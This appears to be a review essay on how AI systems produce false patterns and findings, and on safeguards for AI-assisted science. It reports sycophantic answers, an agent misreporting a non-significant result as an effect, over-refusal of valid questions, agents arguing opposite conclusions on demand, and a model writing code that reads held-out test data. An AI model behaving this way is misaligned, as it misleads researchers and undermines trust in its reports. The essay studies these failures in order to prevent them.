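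Reasoning helps, but not reliably. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (Feng, Chen and Ma, 2026) found that it generally made final answers less sycophantic, but that models sometimes supported a sycophantic answer with calculation errors or one-sided arguments. In three open models, the tendency toward sycophancy changed during the reasoning rather than being fixed once the model had read the prompt. *Reasoning Isn't Enough* collected 4,800 judgements from eight models about whether statements were true. Reasoning models were less inclined than other models to judge a statement true regardless of whether it was, but more inclined than people.

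A bias towards "yes" may also have little to do with the premise. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) separates preferences for one verdict, for the word "yes" and for whichever option comes first. In 1.35 million trials with ten leading models, the largest apparent biases came almost entirely from the word or the order of the options. Several of the newest models instead had a strong preference for one verdict that a simpler test would have missed.

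No one has separated the possible effects of wording in the number-series experiment. The second prompt still asked the models to "explain the regularity" before allowing them to answer "random", so it tested only the effect of permission to reject the premise. A neutral question such as "Is there a regularity in this series?" would show how much the presupposition itself matters.

A presupposition also differs from an opinion. Telling GPT-5.2-Codex that the answer to a question was "yes" hardly changed its conclusions about data, even though sycophancy should make a model sensitive to being told the answer.

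### Changing one thing at a time

The table compares experiments in which researchers changed only the prompt, the training, the weights, the data or the number of analyses.

| What changed | Experiment | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Five models allowed to call a number series random | 73.2% false rules | 22.0% |
| Prompt | Qwen2.5-VL-7B told to abstain if the evidence was insufficient | 44.7% mirages | 7.0% |
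| Training | The same model trained further on matching pictures only | 72.4% mirages for black pictures | 100% |
| Training | The same model also trained to decline unsuitable pictures | 72.4% mirages for black pictures | 0% |
| Training | Image classifier taught to be unsure about noise | 82.5% average confidence on noise | 10% |
| Weights | Largest language model studied by Heap and colleagues, with random weights | High scores for feature descriptions | About the same |
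| Data | Pneumonia rates made equal at two hospitals | AUC 0.899 there, 0.641 elsewhere | 0.739 there, 0.732 elsewhere |
| Number of analyses | Eleven models allowed ten rounds of analysis instead of one | 7.5% false positives | 11.1% |

Changing either the prompt or the training can have a large effect, so neither explains everything. The Qwen model is the most informative case because both changes were tested on it. A better prompt and training each prevented most of its mirages, and training also made the model less sensitive to the prompt.

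The prompt doesn't explain why a model reports a false pattern when the model was free to report none. Gemini 2.5 Flash still gave false rules for 70 of the 100 random series after it was allowed to call them random. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had the same option, in the same words, to answer that a set of genes was unrelated, but GPT-3.5 used it far less often. The models themselves must differ in some way, but comparing finished models can't show whether their design or their training is responsible, because both differ.

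The effect of permission depends on the data even for a single model, as the randomly increasing series of Ishikawa and colleagues show. The table gives the number of false rules per 100 series.

| Model | Random series, with permission | Increasing series, without permission | Increasing series, with permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 17 | 93 | 54 |
| o3 | 6 | 34 | 15 |
| o4-mini | 3 | 44 | 9 |
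| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70 | 56 | 60 |
| Llama 3.3 | 14 | 96 | 80 |

Permission cut Llama's false rules from 100 to 14 on the fully random series, but only from 96 to 80 on the increasing ones. The increasing series were no harder to describe correctly, since a model could say either that they were random or that the numbers rose, but they look more like the series in puzzles. A preference for simple rules could explain the difference, and so could training on texts in which rising numbers usually follow a rule.

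Presupposition can't explain Whisper's errors on silence, because nobody asks it a question. Its training data are a better explanation for phrases such as "thanks for watching". In the study by Barański and colleagues, 1,270 outputs that appeared more than once made up 67% of invented transcripts. Inductive bias may still contribute to the 9.1% that got stuck in a loop, since language models with random weights also repeat themselves.

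Nobody has run the decisive experiment for inductive bias, which would compare language or speech models of different designs after identical training. Whisper produced text for many more non-speech clips than a recogniser with a "blank" label, but the two were trained on different data. The best evidence still comes from image classifiers, where two designs can provably agree on every training image yet disagree completely about inputs far from those images.

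### Selection without a faulty network

When someone runs many analyses and reports the best one, false positives rise even without any of these causes. In the experiments with ten rounds of analysis, they rose even though ordinary software calculated every confidence interval correctly. A person or a simple program that chose results the same way would have the same problem.

Selective reporting can also undo the benefit of a better prompt. When allowed to answer "random", GPT-4.1 gave a false rule for 17% of random series. A user who tried three such series and reported only those with a rule would have at least one false rule to report 43% of the time (1 − 0.83³), or 67% of the time with six series.

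A correction for selection therefore doesn't have to identify what led the model to its choice. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) proposes a replay test, which reruns the whole agent on many smaller samples of the data and uses the results to correct the original p-value. The test data include three published economics experiments in which the treatment has no effect because the researchers either shuffled it or made it up. They created 34 datasets from each experiment and replayed the agent on 240 samples from each dataset, for a total of 24,480 replays. This is expensive, but like any negative control, it treats the agent as a black box.

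### How the causes combine

A false report requires a candidate pattern and a decision to report it, and different causes affect these two steps. Inductive bias and the training data largely determine which candidate patterns the model generates, such as a rule of adding eight each time, the phrase "thanks for watching", or a diagnosis of melanoma from a missing photograph. The prompt and the scoring used in training have more influence on whether the model reports a pattern. Selection increases the number of attempts at finding one.

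This helps to explain why remedies differ in quality. Some only make a model more reluctant to answer. When allowed to say "random", o4-mini also said it of 92 of the 262 series that had a rule with one wrong term, and the Qwen model that was told to abstain refused 38.0% of valid questions. A better remedy improves the model's ability to tell the two situations apart. Retraining Whisper with added recordings of the phrases it tends to invent did this. The retrained models usually wrote fewer invented words and also recognised more real ones. Both kinds of remedy can lower the false positive rate, so that rate alone is not enough to compare them.

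The causes can also reinforce each other. If most training questions have an answer, a model learns to give one, and a prompt that presupposes a pattern strengthens that tendency. If human raters prefer answers that look helpful, training may make the model even more likely to answer as if the pattern exists. In such cases, attributing separate percentages of the error to the prompt and the training would mean little, because the effect of each depends on the other.

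### Similar errors with different causes

Mirages and false rules for random integers probably share a cause. In both, the user asks for something that doesn't exist, and the model has had little training in refusing. Allowing the model to refuse helped in both cases. Confident labels for noise may have a different cause, because most image classifiers have no way to refuse and their scores can grow without limit far from the training data. Training on noise helps classifiers too, so problems that respond to similar remedies may still have different causes.

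The pneumonia networks and the cancer models resemble each other more than they resemble the other cases, because both found real regularities that hospitals, laboratories or faulty processing had introduced into the data. Better prompting is irrelevant here, and rewarding the models for admitting uncertainty would not help much, since the shortcut gave them correct answers on the test data.

Autoencoder features in random networks reflect real structure in the text, so they only resemble false positives, but it is a mistake to treat them as evidence of learning. By contrast, chance alone could easily produce the correlation between five genes and the p53 response with only four cell lines.

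None of the explanations fits misread p-values well. Rewolinski and colleagues had told their agent to answer "no" if it found no evidence of a relationship, yet it correctly calculated a p-value of 0.78 and then claimed an effect. The error therefore can't be blamed on a prompt that presupposed a relationship, on the agent not being allowed to answer "no", or on a test that came out significant by chance. When the researchers replaced the outcomes with pure noise, the agent's average answer was not reliably "yes" for any of the 11 datasets, so it can't usually have made such errors. They also tested a different agent system one step at a time. Small changes to the question or the data affected its choice of the main variables least and its conclusion most. The mistake may therefore arise when an agent puts a correct result into words, but no experiment has yet shown whether training, the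 prompt or something else causes it.

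## What false patterns mean for scientific discovery by AI

The harm from a false positive rate depends on how many of the tested hypotheses are true. Suppose researchers test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true, and each test detects a real effect 80% of the time (80% power). They will confirm 80 of the true hypotheses. At a false positive rate of 5%, they will also report 45 of the 900 false ones, so 64% of their findings are true. At 11%, about the rate that language models reached when they could choose among ten analyses, only 45% are true.

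| True hypotheses per 1,000 | False positive rate | True findings | False findings | Share of findings that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 80 | 45 | 64% |
| 100 | 11% | 80 | 99 | 45% |
| 10 | 5% | 8 | 50 | 14% |
| 10 | 11% | 8 | 109 | 7% |

AI could move a field from the top of this table towards the bottom if it makes ideas and analyses quick to produce. When each test takes months, researchers try their most promising ideas first. Faster analyses let them also try less promising ideas, fewer of which are true.

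Suppose a laboratory tests 100 hypotheses, ten of them true, at a false positive rate of 5%. On average it gets 8 true findings and 4.5 false ones. It then tests 900 more easily generated hypotheses, of which nine are true, and gets another 7 true findings and 45 false ones. The number of true findings has almost doubled, but the share of findings that are true has fallen from 64% to 24%. If one in ten of the added hypotheses had been true, the share would have stayed at 64%, so it fell because a smaller proportion of them were true, not because there were more of them.

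### Phantom evidence

Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, extend this arithmetic from significant p-values to anything that looks convincing, such as a fluent explanation or a realistic image. They measure evidence by the likelihood ratio,

(chance of a convincing result if the claim is true) / (chance of a convincing result if it is false).

Multiplying the prior odds that a claim is true by this ratio gives the odds after seeing the result. In the first row of the table, the ratio is 0.80/0.05 = 16, so the odds go from 1 to 9 to 16 to 9, a probability of 64%. A ratio of 1 would leave the odds unchanged, however impressive the result looked.

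Kamitani and Shirakawa argue that people overestimate the ratio for AI output because they imagine far more possible outputs than the system produces. In their example, a true claim produces a convincing result 90% of the time. An observer imagines a million possible outcomes, so a false claim seems to have a one-in-a-million chance of producing a convincing result by luck, and the ratio seems to be 0.9 × 1,000,000 = 900,000. But the generator reaches only 50 outcomes, so a false claim produces a convincing result one time in 50, and the true ratio is 0.9 × 50 = 45.

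If the researcher makes 20 attempts and keeps the best, the chance that a false claim gets at least one convincing result is

1 − 0.98^20 ≈ 0.33,

and the ratio falls to 0.9/0.33, or about 2.7. Phantom evidence is the gap between the ratio people feel and the true one. The last two columns below show how likely the claim is to be true after the result, for two starting probabilities.

| Basis of the ratio | Ratio | Starting at 10% | Starting at 1% |
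|---|---|---|---|
| A million imagined outcomes | 900,000 | 99.999% | 99.99% |
| 50 real outcomes, one attempt | 45 | 83% | 31% |
| 50 real outcomes, best of 20 attempts | 2.7 | 23% | 3% |

These numbers are illustrative. The last row is slightly too pessimistic, because making 20 attempts would also raise a true claim's chance of producing a convincing result. If that chance rose to nearly 100%, the ratio would be 3.0.

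A more serious difficulty is that nobody knows how many outcomes an audience imagines, so the size of the gap depends on an assumption. Kamitani and Shirakawa accept this, and also that a competent evaluator would measure the role of chance instead of assuming odds of one in a million. Researchers can measure the ratio's denominator by running a negative control on the whole procedure. A control that switches off only the generator would miss the effect of selection.

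The same reasoning explains why better-looking output is not better evidence. Once a scanner has recorded its data, software that sharpens the picture can use only those data and whatever it learned in training, so it can't add information about the patient. Long galleries of successes also add less than they seem to. If n results from the same system have a correlation of r with one another, they are worth only

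n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent results. With a correlation of 0.1, a hundred examples are worth about nine, and no number of examples is worth more than ten.

### Images reconstructed from brain scans

Kamitani and Shirakawa take their main example from their own research field. A volunteer in a brain scanner looks at photographs. A program called the translator converts the recorded voxel activity into numerical features, and an image generator turns those features into a picture. Some of these pictures look strikingly like the photographs.

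In *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity*, Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2024) examined two methods that use text-to-image generators to reconstruct images from brain activity. For one of them, they created null data by shuffling each voxel's values separately across the test photographs. They then generated five images for each photograph and kept the one most like it, as the method's developers had done with real scans. Some of the selected images still looked convincing.

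This was possible partly because the photographs came from the Natural Scenes Dataset, which has about 30,000 brain samples per volunteer but only about 40 clusters of similar pictures, such as aeroplanes, giraffes and tennis. The same clusters appear in the training and test sets. If each generated image belonged to a random cluster, and all clusters were equally common, five attempts would include the right cluster about 12% of the time. The examples therefore show that selection can produce convincing images from shuffled scans, but most shuffled scans would probably give a picture of the wrong thing.

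Real scans did better, mainly because they indicated the kind of picture. To test whether the scans also identified the specific photograph, Shirakawa and colleagues compared the features translated from them with the true features of the test photograph and of all 8,859 training photographs. For the features that guide the text-to-image generator, the right photograph was the closest match almost 0% of the time. This test is hard when many of the photographs are alike, but features from an older method had moderate success.

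They also removed whole clusters from the training data. When the translator had never trained on skiing, for example, it tended to place skiing photographs in other clusters. Its accuracy at naming the cluster was often 0%, where guessing would give 2.5%. Yet it often scored above chance on a popular measure, which tests only whether the predicted features are closer to the right photograph than to one other test photograph. A translator can achieve this from a coarse resemblance.

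Both text-guided methods did much worse on a second dataset, Deeprecon, whose designers had kept the training and test categories separate. They produced realistic images even when the volunteer had seen simple geometric shapes. The older method, which came from Kamitani's own laboratory, reproduced the main structures in both datasets. The laboratory therefore had a stake in the comparison, but the newer methods' failure on geometric shapes is clear from the pictures.

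The images therefore mix a real pattern with an invented one. The scan supplies the category, and the generator fills in a plausible scene. How much evidence such an image provides depends on the test. Kamitani and Shirakawa illustrate this with assumed numbers. If 95% of genuine reconstructions and 90% of spurious ones look realistic, a genuine reconstruction is only 1.06 times as likely to look realistic as a spurious one. If the test is instead to pick the right photograph from 100 similar ones, and genuine reconstructions succeed 90% of the time and spurious ones 1%, a genuine reconstruction is 90 times as likely to succeed.

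Reconstructing what people imagine is harder still, because there may be no photograph to compare with the result. Zhang, Liang and Zhou (2026) found in *Seeing Without Seeing* that every study they reviewed that scored these reconstructions had asked volunteers to recall a picture they had seen before. Published accuracies for five methods were 5.9 to 26.1 percentage points lower for imagined pictures than for seen ones. They propose ten items that such studies should report, including how much the output depends on the brain signal. None of the ten studies they checked reported all of these items in a form that readers could verify. This is a weakness in reporting and doesn't show that the results are wrong.

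### Research ideas that rarely predict nothing

AI systems can also favour positive findings before anyone collects data. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, collected 121,640 preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. They extracted the puzzle each paper addressed and asked 26 language models to propose hypotheses about it, without showing them the authors' hypotheses. In a survey, 6,749 authors then rated the models' ideas about their papers.

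In about 0.8% of the papers, the main hypothesis was a null hypothesis, such as that one thing has no effect on another. Every model proposed null hypotheses much less often. In 90.6% of the cases where the paper's main hypothesis was null, no model proposed a null hypothesis. These counts come from a trained classifier, not from the scientists' ratings, despite the study's title.

Bao and colleagues suggest that the models learned the habit from the scientific literature, since researchers publish positive findings far more readily than null ones. Training on human preferences seems a less likely cause, because models without that training did not consistently propose more nulls. The request may also have contributed, because presenting a puzzle encourages an explanation. But the researchers who wrote the papers were working on the same puzzles, and giving the models the papers' introductions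 did not close the gap.

An AI system that never predicts a null result can still test for one. Its failure to predict nulls matters most when the discovery is that an effect is absent, for instance that a popular supplement does nothing. Bao and colleagues also report that, in a set of 39 million papers, the share without any null statement rose after the release of ChatGPT, though the timing alone can't establish that AI caused the rise.

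Asking several models doesn't produce many independent hypotheses either. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, asked 12 models from four companies for hypotheses that would extend 102 published papers. For papers on materials, ten hypotheses from a single model contained the equivalent of 2.9 distinct ideas, compared with 3.6 when each of the ten came from a different model. For biology the figures were 2.6 and 3.1. If ten models propose the same idea, this is only slightly better evidence than one model proposing it ten times.

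Bao and colleagues found that reasoning models' hypotheses were about as varied as those of human authors. This is compatible with the result from Bisht and colleagues, who compared models with one another and not with people. Scientists working on one paper's puzzle might also converge on a few ideas.

### Mathematics and other fields with a fast check

AI can still make discoveries where a quick check exposes a false answer. One example is the Jacobian conjecture, a problem in algebra first posed in 1939. It concerns formulas that use only addition and multiplication to turn one list of numbers into another of the same length. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a formula stretches or shrinks space around each point. The conjecture was that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another formula of the same kind reverses the first.

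In 2026 a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable disproved the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that it is extremely quick to verify. One only has to calculate the determinant, confirm that it is constant, and find two different inputs that give the same output. No formula can recover the input from that output, because it would have to return both inputs at once.

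Selection does no harm when a calculation can settle whether a counterexample is real. A model could try a million formulas and report only the one that worked, and the result would be just as certain, because a false counterexample fails the calculation however many were tried before it. A false claim has no chance of producing a convincing result, so the likelihood ratio has no upper limit. Proof checkers, which test every step of a formal proof, provide the same protection for longer arguments. But Kamitani and Shirakawa point out that these checkers confirm only the statement as someone has formalised it, which may differ from the theorem the researcher intended.

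Checking a result takes much longer in materials science than in mathematics. Bisht and colleagues note that a proof checker accepts a proof or returns an error within seconds, while a standard quantum calculation for a new material takes hours and only approximates its stability. Making the material can take months, and chemists then have to interpret the measurements. GNoME, an AI system from Google DeepMind, predicted 2.2 million crystal structures, of which other laboratories had independently made 736 by the time its developers published. Most of the rest were untested and may be correct, but a reader can't tell whether a structure is stable from the prediction alone.

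Data analysis is even harder to check than mathematics or programming. A programming agent can run its code, see it fail and correct it. Fa and Culjak (2026) argue in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* that an agent reanalysing one dataset has no comparable check. Each new analysis adds another possible explanation of the same data, and only new measurements can rule some of them out.

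### Adversarial experiments

Fa and Culjak propose that anyone who makes a claim with an agent's help should also have an agent try to refute it. The agent would look for other explanations, run the analyses most likely to break the claim, and design experiments whose outcomes would differ if the claim were false.

Researchers gave two agents the same US health survey to show how easily an agent can support a chosen conclusion. One had to find evidence that people with more vitamin D in their blood have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other had to find no relationship. Both succeeded with defensible methods. The first estimated that a vitamin D level 10 units higher was associated with a depression score 0.045 points lower, with a p-value of 0.0006. The second found no significant relationship, with a p-value of 0.855.

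The two results conflict less than they appear to. Fa and Culjak give the second estimate per unit of vitamin D. Converted to 10 units, its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.05 points lower to 0.06 points higher, which includes the first agent's estimate. The second agent had found an analysis too imprecise to detect the effect, which does not show that there was none. The effect was tiny on a depression scale that runs from 0 to 27.

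This example also shows a weakness in the proposed remedy, because an agent told to refute a claim can search for an unfavourable analysis just as another agent searches for a favourable one, and could make a real effect seem to disappear. POPPER, a system that Fa and Culjak describe, guards against the opposite mistake of accepting a false claim after testing it many times. It runs a series of tests and converts each p-value into an e-value, a number that averages no more than 1 if there is no effect. The system can multiply the e-values together as it goes. If there is no effect, the running product has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so the system can stop at any point without raising the false positive rate above 5%.

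POPPER checked hypotheses as well as biologists with doctoral training did, in a fraction of the time. But it works only with existing databases, so it can't expose flaws in data collection. It also made some errors, such as when an agent treated an association in a single type of blood cell as evidence that a gene had a regulatory role. Refutation by computer is cheap and worth doing routinely, but the experiments that Fa and Culjak consider essential still cost as much as other laboratory work.

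### Software that limits false discoveries

A prompt can ask an agent to correct for the number of tests it runs, but the agent may not do so. *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (Sargsyan, 2025) describes software that applies the correction itself. The agent can't test a hypothesis without the software recording the test and setting the significance threshold.

The method behind it, LORD, gives the whole series of tests an error budget. Each test uses part of the budget, and that part determines how small the test's p-value must be. Each discovery restores some of the budget. In an illustration with five hypotheses, the second has a p-value of 0.048, which would pass at the usual 5% level, but LORD requires 0.0025 or less for that test.

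Sargsyan simulated 2,000 hypotheses, of which 10% were true. The counts below follow from the reported rates.

| Threshold | True findings, out of 200 | False findings | Share of findings that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% for every test | 128 | about 90 | 41% |
| Set by LORD | 58 | about 1 | 1.1% |

The LORD procedure removed nearly all the false findings, but also more than half of the true ones. It was stricter than it had to be to meet the target of keeping the share of false findings below 5%. A drug company about to start an expensive trial may still prefer the shorter list, but a laboratory that can retest everything cheaply may accept more false findings in order to keep more of the true ones.

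The correction works only if the p-values are valid. In an experiment on wine data, an agent proposed five ideas for improving a classifier, and three passed LORD's thresholds with p-values below 0.0001. But the statistical test had treated 30 overlapping samples as independent. A valid test on separate data gave the same three ideas p-values between 0.125 and 1. When there was nothing to find, the faulty test gave a significant result 37% of the time, compared with 4.9% for the valid one, so the software also chooses the test.

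Sargsyan's software is also meant to keep the test data away from the agent. Sargsyan told Claude Sonnet 4.6 where the test data were and instructed it to write analysis code that would load any test data it could find. Every working version of the code did so. With ordinary instructions, the model never tried to read the file. When Sargsyan ran the data-loading code in a sealed environment without the file, no version could load the data. Sargsyan had tested this environment separately but had not yet connected it to the rest of the software.

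The main drawback is that the software needs a lot of data, because it must test each hypothesis on data that no earlier decision has used. With a larger dataset of 6,000 points, it found all three real improvements and rejected both false ones. The software can't detect an unfair comparison, such as a new method that looks good only because the agent compared it with a poor one. It also wouldn't catch a shortcut feature, such as the rulers in photographs of skin cancer, because the feature would give valid p-values.

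### Preregistering for the next model

Preregistration means publishing an analysis plan before collecting the data, so that the results can't influence the plan. It offers little protection when a language model labels the data, because a researcher can secretly try many prompts and then register the one that gives the desired result. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes registering the prompt and settings for a model that hasn't been released yet. The researcher then has to use the first suitable model that comes out.

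They tested the idea on two tasks with known answers. In one, models judged which of 100 peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI, and none were. In the other, models read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. They should have chosen the second day about half the time. Each of 20 models was tested with 11 combinations of prompts and settings. A combination counted as a successful manipulation if it led a model to label at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or to choose the second day in at least 53% of the pairs.

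Of the successful manipulations, 17 of 23 (73.9%) for the peer reviews and 32 of 44 (72.7%) for the diaries failed on the next model. Thomas and colleagues also preregistered the experiment itself. When the next suitable model, Grok 4.20, came out six days later, six of the seven manipulations that had worked on the previous model failed.

The result for the diaries is weaker than it looks because 53% is a very low threshold. A model answering by coin toss would choose the second day at least 53 times in 100 about 31% of the time. The next model would then fall short 69% of the time, close to the 72.7% observed. Most of these manipulations may therefore have succeeded with the first model by luck, rather than because it was easier to mislead than the next. Only two of the rates in this task reached 59%, the paper's threshold for significance at the 5% level. Thomas and colleagues deliberately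 set the 53% threshold low to detect small shifts.

The protocol is useful either way, since luck is one of the things it should remove. It also preserved real effects. When the researchers changed the mix of diaries so that the second day really was lower more often, the next model detected the effect about as often as the same model did on a second attempt. The protocol adds a delay, which had a median of 10.3 days during the period they studied.

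The protection is incomplete, because about a quarter of the manipulations carried over to the next model. It also does nothing about errors that models share. If every model mistakes slang for anger, the next one will probably report the same false difference between two towns.

Correcting for selection across a whole field requires a record of what researchers and their AI agents have tried. Bisht and colleagues propose a public register in which AI systems would enter every hypothesis before testing it. Software could make each entry automatically, so this would take little effort, and readers could see how many failures lay behind a success. There is no evidence yet on how well the register would work, and owners could still hide their systems' failures by not registering them.

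### The case for more hypotheses

The strongest argument for hypotheses that take little effort to generate is that a low share of true findings can be temporary. The laboratory that tested 1,000 hypotheses had about 15 true findings and 49 false ones. Suppose it repeats all 64 experiments on new samples, again with 80% power and a 5% false positive rate.

| | True findings | False findings | Share true |
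|---|---|---|---|
| 100 hypotheses, tested once | 8 | 4.5 | 64% |
| 100 hypotheses, positives retested | 6.4 | 0.2 | 97% |
| 1,000 hypotheses, tested once | 15.2 | 49 | 24% |
| 1,000 hypotheses, positives retested | 12.2 | 2.5 | 83% |

After retesting, the larger search has produced almost twice as many true findings as the smaller one, and five in six of its findings are true. A third round of testing would remove nearly all the remaining false findings. Failed hypotheses are also useful if the laboratory publishes them. Kamitani and Shirakawa accept that a convincing output with no value as evidence can still be a good source of ideas, as long as researchers don't present it as a confirmed result.

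The calculation assumes that the second experiment has an independent chance of exposing each error. This holds for random errors but not for artefacts. Repeating the cancer microbiome study with the same contaminated databases would have reproduced most of its false signatures.

It also assumes that someone can run the 64 extra experiments. Codreanu and colleagues (September 2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. These are the scientists' own impressions, but they fit the view in Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) that the most urgent question for science funders is how to validate AI-generated ideas. According to Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), experiments have confirmed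 few AI discoveries so far.

When laboratories can't test every hypothesis, the benefit of generating more depends on choosing the right ones to test, which language models are not yet good at. In the study by Bao and colleagues, three models' ratings correlated with the scientists' ratings at 0.35 at most, because the models gave nearly every idea a moderately high score. Two of the models also rated AI-generated hypotheses as more novel than the authors' own. On average, DeepSeek-R1 gave the AI-generated hypotheses 7.30 out of 9 and the authors' hypotheses 6.20, while Gemini 2.5 Flash gave them 6.67 and 4.36.

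Bao and colleagues trained a smaller model on the scientists' ratings, and it predicted the scientists' preferences up to 27% better than leading models did. But the scientists preferred ideas that resembled their own work, and their ratings don't measure whether a hypothesis is true. To learn that, a laboratory could test a random sample of the ideas the model ranked low alongside those it ranked high, and compare how many in each group passed.
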